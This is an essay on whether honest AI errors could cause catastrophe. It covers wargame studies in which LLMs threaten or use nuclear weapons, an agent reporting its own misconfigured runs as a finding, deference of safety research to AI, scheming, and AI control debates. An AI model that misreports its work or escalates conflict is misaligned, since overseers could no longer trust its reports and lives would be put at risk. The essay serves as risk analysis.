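These games mainly measure models' preferences. A model that launches a missile to help its country win may have understood the situation correctly. To count the launch as an honest mistake, researchers would need to show that the model was wrong about something, such as what the other side was about to do.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, comes closest to measuring that. He had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players predicted the other's next action, announced what they intended to do, and then chose an action, which could be different. The possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which counted as 1,000 points. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played against a copy of itself:

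| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war | Average error in predicting the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 85 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 149 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 97 points |

The first three columns of percentages mostly reflect what the models were willing to do, and the last column measures how wrong they were. When models underestimated an opponent, they did so by 135 to 179 points on average. Several of the worst errors came just before a deadline. In one game, Claude was well ahead with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's repeated false alarms might hide a real strike, but still predicted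 only a threat.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began with an accident, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. The accidents were random, so they weren't the model's errors, but GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far that one accident was enough to cause an all-out war.

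Deadlines made the models more aggressive. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern from 320 games with four models. War broke out in 65% of the basic games, in 42.5% of games where the players could communicate, and in every game where the players knew it would end after ten rounds. A model that looks restrained in an open-ended test could therefore be much more aggressive in a crisis with an ultimatum.

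In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of games. They asked eight models for advice in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these answers were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, although its predecessor had used tactical nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games. This difference suggests that the design of a test affects the results at least as much as the model does.

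Jensen and colleagues did not define correct answers, so they measured tendencies rather than mistakes. Still, the models' inconsistency suggests that some of their answers were wrong. The models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. It is hard to believe that the two options would be equally good in a quarter of nuclear crises. A leader who asked only once could not know that the next run might have recommended the opposite.

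Not every experiment finds aggressive models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in simulations of four real crises. The models' choices were close to people's at first and diverged in later rounds. The models' explanations emphasized stability and cooperation, with little reasoning about adversaries. This is reassuring about their intentions, but less reassuring about how they would cope with an enemy trying to deceive them.

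None of these studies shows how often a model would make a serious mistake in a real crisis. The models received only the information the researchers wrote, and no lives depended on their decisions. The models tested are also older than the best models of late 2026.

### Limits on military AI

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count similar commitments from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. These are political promises, and they cover only the decision, not the information behind it. An AI system could give a leader a false warning of attack, like the one Stanislav Petrov rejected in 1983, and a leader who launched missiles in response would still have kept the promise.

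The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whether or not they use AI, but there are no international rules specifically for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing such rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

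Any agreement to limit military reliance on AI will be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. So each side would still have reason to fear that the other was relying on AI more than it admitted.

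Rules that only require a human decision may also fail to prevent such errors. If Petraeus is right, a person approved the strike on Minab, so such a rule would have changed nothing. Requiring someone to compare every target's file with a recent satellite image might have saved the school, but it would also have slowed the campaign.

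## Errors in research and in building new technology

Better record-keeping might have saved the school at Minab, because some analysts had noticed the playground, but a research agent can run into a danger that nobody has noticed. Shah and colleagues named research as the other setting where a mistake might do severe harm, and gave the example of a form of life that doesn't exist yet.

### Mirror life

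Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Cells build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite versions. A bacterium made entirely of these opposite versions would be *mirror life*, and in principle it should grow and divide like any other bacterium.

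In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, one made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. They argued, with a supporting 299-page technical report, that living things recognize and attack one another's molecules largely by shape. Immune cells cut up a bacterium's proteins and display the pieces to alert other immune cells, but the enzymes that do the cutting wouldn't fit mirror proteins. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect a mirror bacterium. It couldn't easily digest some ordinary food, but it could live on nutrients that have no left or right form, and some kinds might make their own food from sunlight. The scientists concluded that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in many plants and animals, including people, and could spread through ecosystems with little to stop them.

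This is all inference, because nobody has made a mirror cell. The scientists thought making one would take at least ten years, and they were open to reconsidering if strong evidence showed that mirror life would be safe.

The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala had been working toward a mirror cell and stopped after studying the risks. The work had a good purpose. The body breaks down mirror-image drugs slowly, so they could last longer than ordinary ones, and mirror bacteria might produce them cheaply. But the resistance to enzymes that makes the drugs useful would also help make the bacteria dangerous. An AI agent told to cut the cost of mirror drugs could get the chemistry right and also plan to make mirror bacteria.

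The training data of today's models presumably covers the scientists' warning about mirror life, so an agent is now fairly unlikely to create it by honest mistake. Such mistakes are more of a worry with hazards that no one has written about.

### Questions nobody thinks to ask

Shah and colleagues compare their unexpectedly destructive compound to ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. They cite *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, for the point that questioning the model wouldn't reveal such a danger.

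Wentworth's earlier *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* describes a related hypothetical case. Someone asks a future language model to design a fusion generator cheap enough to build in a garage. The design works, and the user puts the plans online without ever asking whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have said yes if asked. Anyone can now build a nuclear weapon at home, and nobody can withdraw the plans.

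The two cases need different remedies because anyone could have learned the answer about the generator by asking, but the model that designed the compound could not have answered. In the comments on Wentworth's 2022 post, the user leogao divides the second case into negligence, where an AI system could have foreseen the harm, and failures where it tried its hardest and still missed it. leogao thinks the latter are basically unavoidable, even if researchers solve alignment perfectly.

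Another commenter, Buck, proposed asking the AI system a very general question, such as whether people would be happy with the outcome of its plan, and repeating it every five minutes if necessary. Wentworth replied that this misses effects that people wouldn't notice but would hate if they noticed them. People would already need some idea of what to look for to ask about those effects.

William_S, also in the comments, had the more promising idea of training a model to criticize plans. It would get a reward of 1 if its criticism convinced people that they would be unhappy with the outcome, and 0 otherwise. This would reward the model for mentioning the bomb without being asked, but also for making good plans sound bad, so William_S would add something like a debate to test the criticisms. This approach could plausibly have caught the problem with the generator. It would help much less with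 the compound, unless the critic knew some chemistry that the designer didn't.

Wentworth thinks safety has to be part of the system's design, because a danger left to users is like a die that someone rolls every time they use it. A commenter on the fusion post answered that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned from accidents, so the risk can fall over time. A constant 1% chance of disaster each year adds up to about 63% over a century. If the chance starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the total chance always stays below 10%. But people can learn this way only from disasters that leave them able to try again.

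### From a design to a disaster

When an agent designs something dangerous, the design still has to be built. To build a mirror bacterium, people would have to order materials, pay for years of laboratory work and satisfy funders and safety committees, and anyone involved could object. One commenter on the fusion post noted that a truck driver had built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources, as a hobby. This hasn't led to homemade nuclear weapons, because the materials are hard to get and hard to hide.

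Outside checks are the best reason to think that a research mistake would rarely become a catastrophe, but they are weaker against unknown hazards. Governments control enriched uranium because they know what it does. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of known pathogens, but a new kind of danger wouldn't be on the list. Suppliers, funders and regulators might all check carefully and miss it for the same reason the agent did.

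An invention can pass an accurate safety test and still cause harm that the test didn't cover, as happened with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated one as a new refrigerant by inhaling it and blowing out a candle. Refrigerants at the time could poison people or catch fire, and this one did neither. Companies had sold CFCs for more than 40 years when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that the chemicals would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light.

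The delay between the invention of CFCs and the worst of their damage saved the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and CFCs couldn't multiply on their own, as mirror bacteria could. The warning about mirror bacteria also came early, at least ten years before anyone was likely to create them.

AI could leave less time to debate new technology. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate by Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) that AI is more likely than not to produce at least a century of technological progress in a decade. If so, the ten years biologists expected to have to debate mirror life could shrink to one. And if an agent can order experiments from an automated laboratory, the work would involve fewer people who might object.

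### Handing AI research to AI

Research on AI itself faces fewer physical obstacles, because an agent can design an experiment, run it and help train the next model using only computers it already has. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the abilities needed for this work are also getting harder to measure.

DeepMind's plan anticipates that AI systems may take over more safety research, because progress could become too fast for people to keep up. The plan sets mistakes aside, yet it may rely on AI systems not to make them. Suppose an AI system doing this research sincerely but wrongly concludes that its successor is safe. If the successor then does harm, that would count as misalignment under DeepMind's categories, even though an honest mistake led to its approval.

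Ryan Greenblatt examines this situation in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. He uses "deferring to AIs" to mean handing them virtually all the work of building safe successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. He mostly assumes that developers have separately ruled out *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly works against them. Even then, the system has to do well on confusing, open-ended work that nobody can check effectively.

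Greenblatt's hope is that the first such systems don't have to be perfect. If they are good enough, they will make their successors more aligned and wiser, and those will do the same for the next generation. A simple model shows what "good enough" might mean. Suppose the first generation has 100 hidden flaws, and each generation adds 20 new ones to its successor. The number of flaws eventually settles at

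new flaws per generation ÷ share of old flaws fixed

The number of flaws falls toward 50 if each generation finds and fixes 40% of those it inherits, but rises toward 200 if each fixes only 10%. Flaws that no generation can recognize keep accumulating.

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this self-correcting process is real, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to start. Staying in it might take almost no extra effort, or ten times as much as making AI more capable. The systems might not be able to determine how much effort is needed, because it is hard to evaluate whether the work is good enough. He tentatively puts the chance of success at ">90%?" (the question mark is his) if the project has a small lead over its rivals, perhaps a month, and people have already made a good start, which he expects to be difficult.

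Greenblatt also disagrees with DeepMind's view that greater capability is a major part of the solution to mistakes. He would hand the job over to systems only slightly more capable than it requires. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming, and he suspects that beyond some point, extra capability makes it harder to get sincere, careful work on tasks nobody can check.

### Is checking easier than doing?

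Wentworth thinks plausible but wrong research is a bigger danger than scheming. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that a company will probably ask an early, powerful AI system how to align a much more powerful one. This can go wrong without any deception. The answer will look good to the company, and perhaps to the system, but it will contain a flaw that neither notices. The company will then build the more powerful system and discover the flaw only when it is too late to correct.

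Some of these errors wouldn't be honest mistakes in DeepMind's sense, because they would come from a fault in the model's training. If developers reward research that convinces them, the model may learn to be convincing even when it is wrong.

The main argument for optimism comes from Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when he wrote *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Checking a completed sudoku is much faster than solving one, and reviewing a paper takes far less time than writing it. If the same is true of safety research, people could supervise AI systems that do it better than humans can. Greenblatt adds that experiments could settle many current disagreements among experts, and that AI systems would supply enough labor to run them.

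Some claims are much easier to check than others. A sudoku solution is easy to check because every rule is known and every square is visible. It is harder to check that a refrigerant is harmless, because that requires knowing that nobody has overlooked anything. Midgley could show in a minute that CFCs didn't burn, but it took 44 years for someone to find the problem with ozone. Much safety research involves both kinds of claim. People can check whether a training method reduced lying in a test, and they can repeat the check, but they can't test whether the method will still work in a system far more capable than any they have built.

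Critics can narrow that gap by looking for specific faults, since one real fault is enough to reject a plan. Finding no faults is much weaker evidence that the plan is sound, particularly if the critics think alike. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* proposes a varied group of AI simulations of one trusted researcher, in the hope that they would make slightly different mistakes and correct one another. But different models' errors are highly correlated, which suggests that slight differences wouldn't be enough.

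Warnings may also get lost as results move up through a large AI project. Shah and colleagues compare this with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which senior managers didn't take engineers' concerns seriously enough. An agent that combines the work of 50 others might read only their conclusions and never learn that one result depended on a doubtful assumption.

### How models do on real research tasks

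Epoch AI ran an earlier round of its workplace tests in October 2026, with six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of Epoch's requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

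GPT-6 Astra made an error very close to the kind that worries Wentworth. While running a small experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It had set the limit itself, so this was closer to negligence than to a missing fact, but nothing suggests it was trying to mislead anyone. If an agent made the same error while testing whether its successor had a dangerous ability, it could wrongly report that the ability was absent.

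In Epoch's November tests, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

Models have also done poorly at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

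These results give some support to Leike, because Epoch's staff could see what was wrong with the work. But the staff know these jobs well and would have done them better than the models did. The problem Greenblatt describes begins when models are better than their supervisors and other models have to do much of the checking. The November tests are less encouraging about that kind of checking, since the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

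## Whether error rates make catastrophe plausible

None of the error rates measured so far is a rate of catastrophes. To get from one to the other, someone has to multiply by several other numbers, and researchers have measured few of them. A simple estimate of the expected number of severe events per year is

consequential decisions per year × chance of a harmful error × share of decisions in which an error could be severe × chance that every safeguard fails

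Suppose AI agents make a million consequential decisions a year, and one in 1,000 contains a harmful error. That makes 1,000 harmful errors a year. If an error could be severe in only one decision in 1,000, about one of those errors a year is potentially severe. If safeguards miss one in 100 of these potentially severe errors, the expected number of severe events is 0.01 a year, or about one a century.

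Now suppose the safeguards often miss the same errors the agents make, perhaps because both rely on the same incomplete records, and so fail half the time. The expected number rises to 0.5 a year, or one every two years, even though the agents are as accurate as before.

All four inputs are invented, and the evidence for real values is thin:

| Input | Invented value | What researchers have measured |
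|---|---|---|
| Consequential decisions per year | 1,000,000 | Samples of agents' actions at single companies, but no total |
| Chance of a harmful error | 1 in 1,000 | Rates in simulated tasks, but not in ordinary use |
| Share of decisions in which an error could be severe | 1 in 1,000 | Nothing |
| Chance that every safeguard fails | 1 in 100, or 1 in 2 | Miss rates for single safeguards in tests, such as 11% for Anthropic's automatic check |

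Incident reports can't fill these gaps because they don't record how many opportunities for error there were. Pan and colleagues add that nobody has quantified how much the recommended controls improve reliability in practice.

The second input has a more basic problem. Engineers usually define reliability as the chance that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why nobody can yet state this number for AI agents. It isn't clear what counts as a failure, since an agent can reach the right result by unsafe steps. Nobody can list all the tasks, web pages and tools an agent will encounter, and its surroundings change as people update software and data.

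Multiplying averages can also mislead, because agents may err more in unfamiliar emergencies, where the stakes are often highest. If errors are ten times as common in decisions where a mistake could be severe, the first estimate rises from 0.01 to 0.1 a year.

Uncertainty about how often the safeguards fail also raises the estimate. Someone might be 90% sure that they fail 1% of the time, but allow a 10% chance that they fail half the time. The average failure rate is then 5.9%, so the expected number of severe events is 0.059 a year, nearly six times the first estimate. Most of that comes from the 10% chance that the safeguards fail half the time.

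A short period without a severe event is weak evidence that such events are rare. If they happened at an average rate of 0.5 a year, there would still be a 37% chance of getting through two years without one.

### Targets in aviation and industry

The first estimate, 0.01 a year, is roughly one severe event per million hours. Regulators demand far lower rates for much smaller disasters. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator on airliner systems, ties the permitted rate of a failure to its consequences:

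| Severity | Effect on passengers | Highest average rate, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 per 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 per 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 per 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 per billion flight hours |

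These rates apply to each way a system can fail, and an aircraft has many. British regulators derived the last figure while certifying Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and divided the allowance equally among them.

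The billion-hour figure is therefore a rough limit. The FAA says it is not an accident-rate goal, and that meeting it is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. A separate rule says that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also asks manufacturers to check that the failures they treat as independent are in fact independent.

An equivalent rule for AI agents might be that no single false belief should be able to lead to severe harm. A company would break this rule if all its safeguards relied on the same maintenance record.

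Industrial plants follow a similar approach. IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic safety systems, sets separate targets for systems that rarely have to act and for those that act often or continuously. PR electronics, a manufacturer, puts the dividing line at once a year. At the strictest level, a system that rarely acts, such as an emergency shutoff valve, must fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. One that works continuously must have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

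Confusing the two targets would be a serious mistake with AI agents. One failure in 10,000 is very good for a valve that closes once a year, but at that rate an agent taking 1,000 consequential decisions a day would fail about once every ten days. To meet the hourly target, an agent taking 100 such decisions an hour could fail dangerously at most once in ten billion decisions. The Princeton team's 130 runs on airline tasks were too few to rule out even a 2% violation rate.

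An agent doesn't have to meet these targets itself if a shield that meets them blocks its unsafe actions, at least for dangers that engineers can specify.

### What testing can show

If an agent has a chance p of a serious error in each trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that an agent's true error rate is below p, engineers need about 3 ÷ p trials without an error. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million error-free trials. If they see one error, they need about 4.7 million trials in all. If they then change the model to prevent that error, the earlier trials no longer measure the error rate of the agent they plan to use.

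Butler and Finelli did similar calculations at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a flight system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

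Fixing faults as they are found during testing doesn't save enough time. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first bug was removed and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The early fixes lower the failure rate quickly because they remove the faults that show up most often.

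Developers may be able to shorten testing by running many copies of an AI agent in simulation. At ten minutes per trial, three million trials would take one copy 57 years, but 1,000 copies could finish in three weeks. Butler and Finelli note that a system that receives one input a month, and needs only a tenth of a second to process it in a test, could reach their target in 16 days of testing. But they add that someone also has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

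For honest mistakes, the bigger problem is what the simulation leaves out. Suppose a power company tests its agent on three million simulated switching orders, all with complete maintenance records. The agent might pass every trial and still burn out the first real line whose wear nobody recorded. The company could improve the test by removing records at random to see whether the agent notices, but it could do this only for kinds of missing information it had thought of.

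Some engineers are more optimistic about measuring reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, merely following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce the risk. An agent with a narrow, repetitive job would be a good candidate for such measurement, unlike a general-purpose agent that designs compounds.

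Aviation relies on more than testing to show that its worst failures are rare enough. The FAA says exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and accepts a disciplined development process as a way to minimize errors. Engineers have no equally well-established method for large neural networks, because developers train them instead of writing their rules line by line.

### When a few errors do most of the damage

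The estimate so far treats an error as either severe or not. Actual losses vary enormously, and the average can depend almost entirely on a few huge ones. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*. Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues found this pattern in 15 years of North American blackouts, where very large ones were far more common than a bell curve would predict.

In a common model, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

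(m ÷ x)^α

where m is the smallest loss that counts, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Suppose agents make 1,000 harmful errors a year, each costing at least $10,000:

| α | Losses above $1 million | Losses above $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One every 10 years | One every 10 trillion years |
| 1 | 10 a year | One every 100,000 years |
| 0.5 | 100 a year | One every 10 years |

The same number of errors can be almost harmless to humanity or disastrous, depending on α. Careful records of ordinary losses would help to estimate α, but trillion-dollar losses are a million times larger than million-dollar ones, and the pattern may not hold that far.

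Pan and colleagues say that heavy-tailed severity is common with AI agents, but they give no data, and incidents are published too selectively to settle the question.

Losses also have an upper limit, which depends largely on the agent's authority. An agent with a $10,000 trading account can't lose a million dollars, whatever the formula predicts. This is a good reason to limit what an agent controls before trying to make it slightly more accurate, because halving the error rate only halves the number of huge losses, while a working cap prevents them. The cap fails if the damage can spread beyond what the agent controls, as it can on a power grid.

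### The comparison with human error

Shah and colleagues rely on how rarely human mistakes have caused severe harm, rather than attempting a calculation like this. Their argument could be wrong about the human record, or that record could be a poor guide to AI.

The human record is good but imperfect. In 1977 an H1N1 flu virus almost identical to strains from about 1950 began to spread around the world. Many scientists think it came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, and by one estimate it killed 700,000 people. If those scientists are right, a human mistake may already have caused severe harm, depending on how society defines it.

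Even if no human mistake had caused severe harm in the 80 years since the first nuclear weapons, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 4% a year. This follows from the same rule that requires three million trials. The true rate could be far lower, but the record alone couldn't establish that.

Near misses offer some further evidence. On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found nothing, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. This safeguard worked because the radars didn't depend on the faulty data, but the incident also shows how close an honest mistake could come to starting a nuclear war.

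How worrying such cases are depends on how likely each was to end badly. Suppose there have been ten serious nuclear false alarms. If each had a 1% chance of leading to war, the world had about a 90% chance of avoiding war. If each had a 10% chance, the world had only about a 35% chance of avoiding it. The absence of war is consistent with both estimates, so people who accept the same history can reasonably disagree about how well the safeguards work.

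The comparison is harder to apply to AI. Safety engineers have had generations to learn how people fail, yet the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of flight crew errors. It has manufacturers consult pilots and other specialists, and sometimes run simulator tests, to check that a crew will notice a warning and have time to respond. Engineers have only a few years of experience with AI agents, and the models change every few months. Safety engineering may well work for agents eventually, but it may not work for them yet.

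Agents also work in greater numbers and at greater speed than people, though their mistakes can be easier to correct. Suppose both human operators and agents have a bad habit that causes an error in one decision in 10,000:

- The people make 1,000 decisions a day, so an error happens about every ten days. If the company takes six months to notice the habit and retrain everyone, it will have about 18 errors.
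- The agents make 100,000 decisions a day, so there are about ten errors a day. If monitoring reveals the habit and the developer fixes every copy within two days, there will be about 20 errors.

The agents have made far fewer errors per decision than people. If the errors are small, this is a strong argument for using the agents, and better monitoring makes it stronger. But if a single error could be severe, correcting it afterward comes too late to prevent the harm. The agents will also reach that error in a few hours, while people would have taken ten days. Faster correction can prevent severe harm only if smaller errors reveal the problem first.

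The similarity of agents weakens another part of DeepMind's argument. Shah and colleagues say that settings where a few actions could plausibly cause severe harm without an adversary are rare, and suggest simply banning AI from them. They are probably right about most single agents. The ban would also be very effective, because it would remove the decisions that contribute most to the risk. However, it wouldn't cover corporate treasury departments, where one agent's mistake does no great harm but thousands of similar agents making the same mistake at once could cause a bank run.

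On balance, DeepMind's comparison is persuasive for a single agent in an industry that already has independent sensors, automatic limits and tested backups. It is much less persuasive where many agents share a model and a source of information, or where operators have removed the safeguards that contained human error. It justifies little confidence in weapons research and war, which DeepMind partly accepts by naming research and military use as exceptions.

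### Other views of the danger

The 2026 International AI Safety Report is more cautious than DeepMind about reliability, though it doesn't predict catastrophe from honest mistakes. It finds that current methods can reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. It adds that agents increase the risk because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. The report discusses the most extreme outcomes mainly under loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control. It says current systems lack the abilities to do this, and that experts disagree about how likely it is.

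In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside give accidents a bigger role, listing organizational failures as one of four main sources of catastrophic risk, alongside malicious use, racing between developers and rogue AI. They use disasters such as *Challenger* and Chernobyl to argue that accidents can be catastrophic even without malice or competition. Their argument is close to Perrow's view of complex, tightly coupled systems, and to Hägele and colleagues' forecast of "industrial accidents".

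Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, expect AI to follow a path more like that of earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organizations adopt AI slowly where safety is critical, and that companies and regulators can handle accidents much as they have before. If adoption stays slow, the number of consequential decisions made by AI will also grow slowly, leaving time to learn from small failures. But some organizations already use agents on live databases and cloud systems, which suggests that this caution varies widely between industries.

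People who hold these positions disagree more about how far organizations will trust agents despite their errors than about how often agents err. Pan and colleagues recommend starting with work that people confirm, and keeping irreversible actions restricted until the controls have been shown to work in the field. These precautions could let an organization tolerate a fairly high error rate, and skipping them could put it in danger even with a much better agent.

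### Could an honest error be existential?

A severe disaster would become existential only if it also went through the further stages that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, from uncontrolled spread to failed recovery. If one severe event in 100 spread beyond control, and one in 100 of those caused permanent ruin, the first estimate of 0.01 severe events a year would imply one existential catastrophe per million years. The pessimistic estimate of 0.5 would imply one every 20,000 years.

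These extra numbers are even less reliable than the earlier ones because there are no past cases to count. Humanity's survival is little help in estimating them, since nobody would be here to record an extinction. The calculation shows only that a fairly high chance of severe harm is compatible with a very low chance of extinction.

Errors in infrastructure and finance seem unlikely to meet these conditions by themselves. A continent-wide blackout could kill a great many people, but engineers elsewhere would still have working equipment and the knowledge to make more. A financial collapse would not destroy farms or factories.

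An AI system could help start a nuclear war by giving a false warning, but even a nuclear war wouldn't necessarily cause permanent ruin. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war within a century at about one in 1,000, and he considered nuclear war itself much more likely than that.

The clearest way an honest error could cause an existential catastrophe without a war or a hostile AI system is through a technology that reproduces itself. If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, a similar organism that nobody recognized as dangerous could keep spreading no matter what the agent did next. The agent would still need laboratories and people to build the organism, and some human populations might survive in isolation. These obstacles make an existential catastrophe unlikely but don't rule it out.

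A well-meaning agent doing AI research could cause a catastrophe less directly, by wrongly certifying a more powerful system as safe. The agent wouldn't resist people who tried to correct the error, but the system it approved might.
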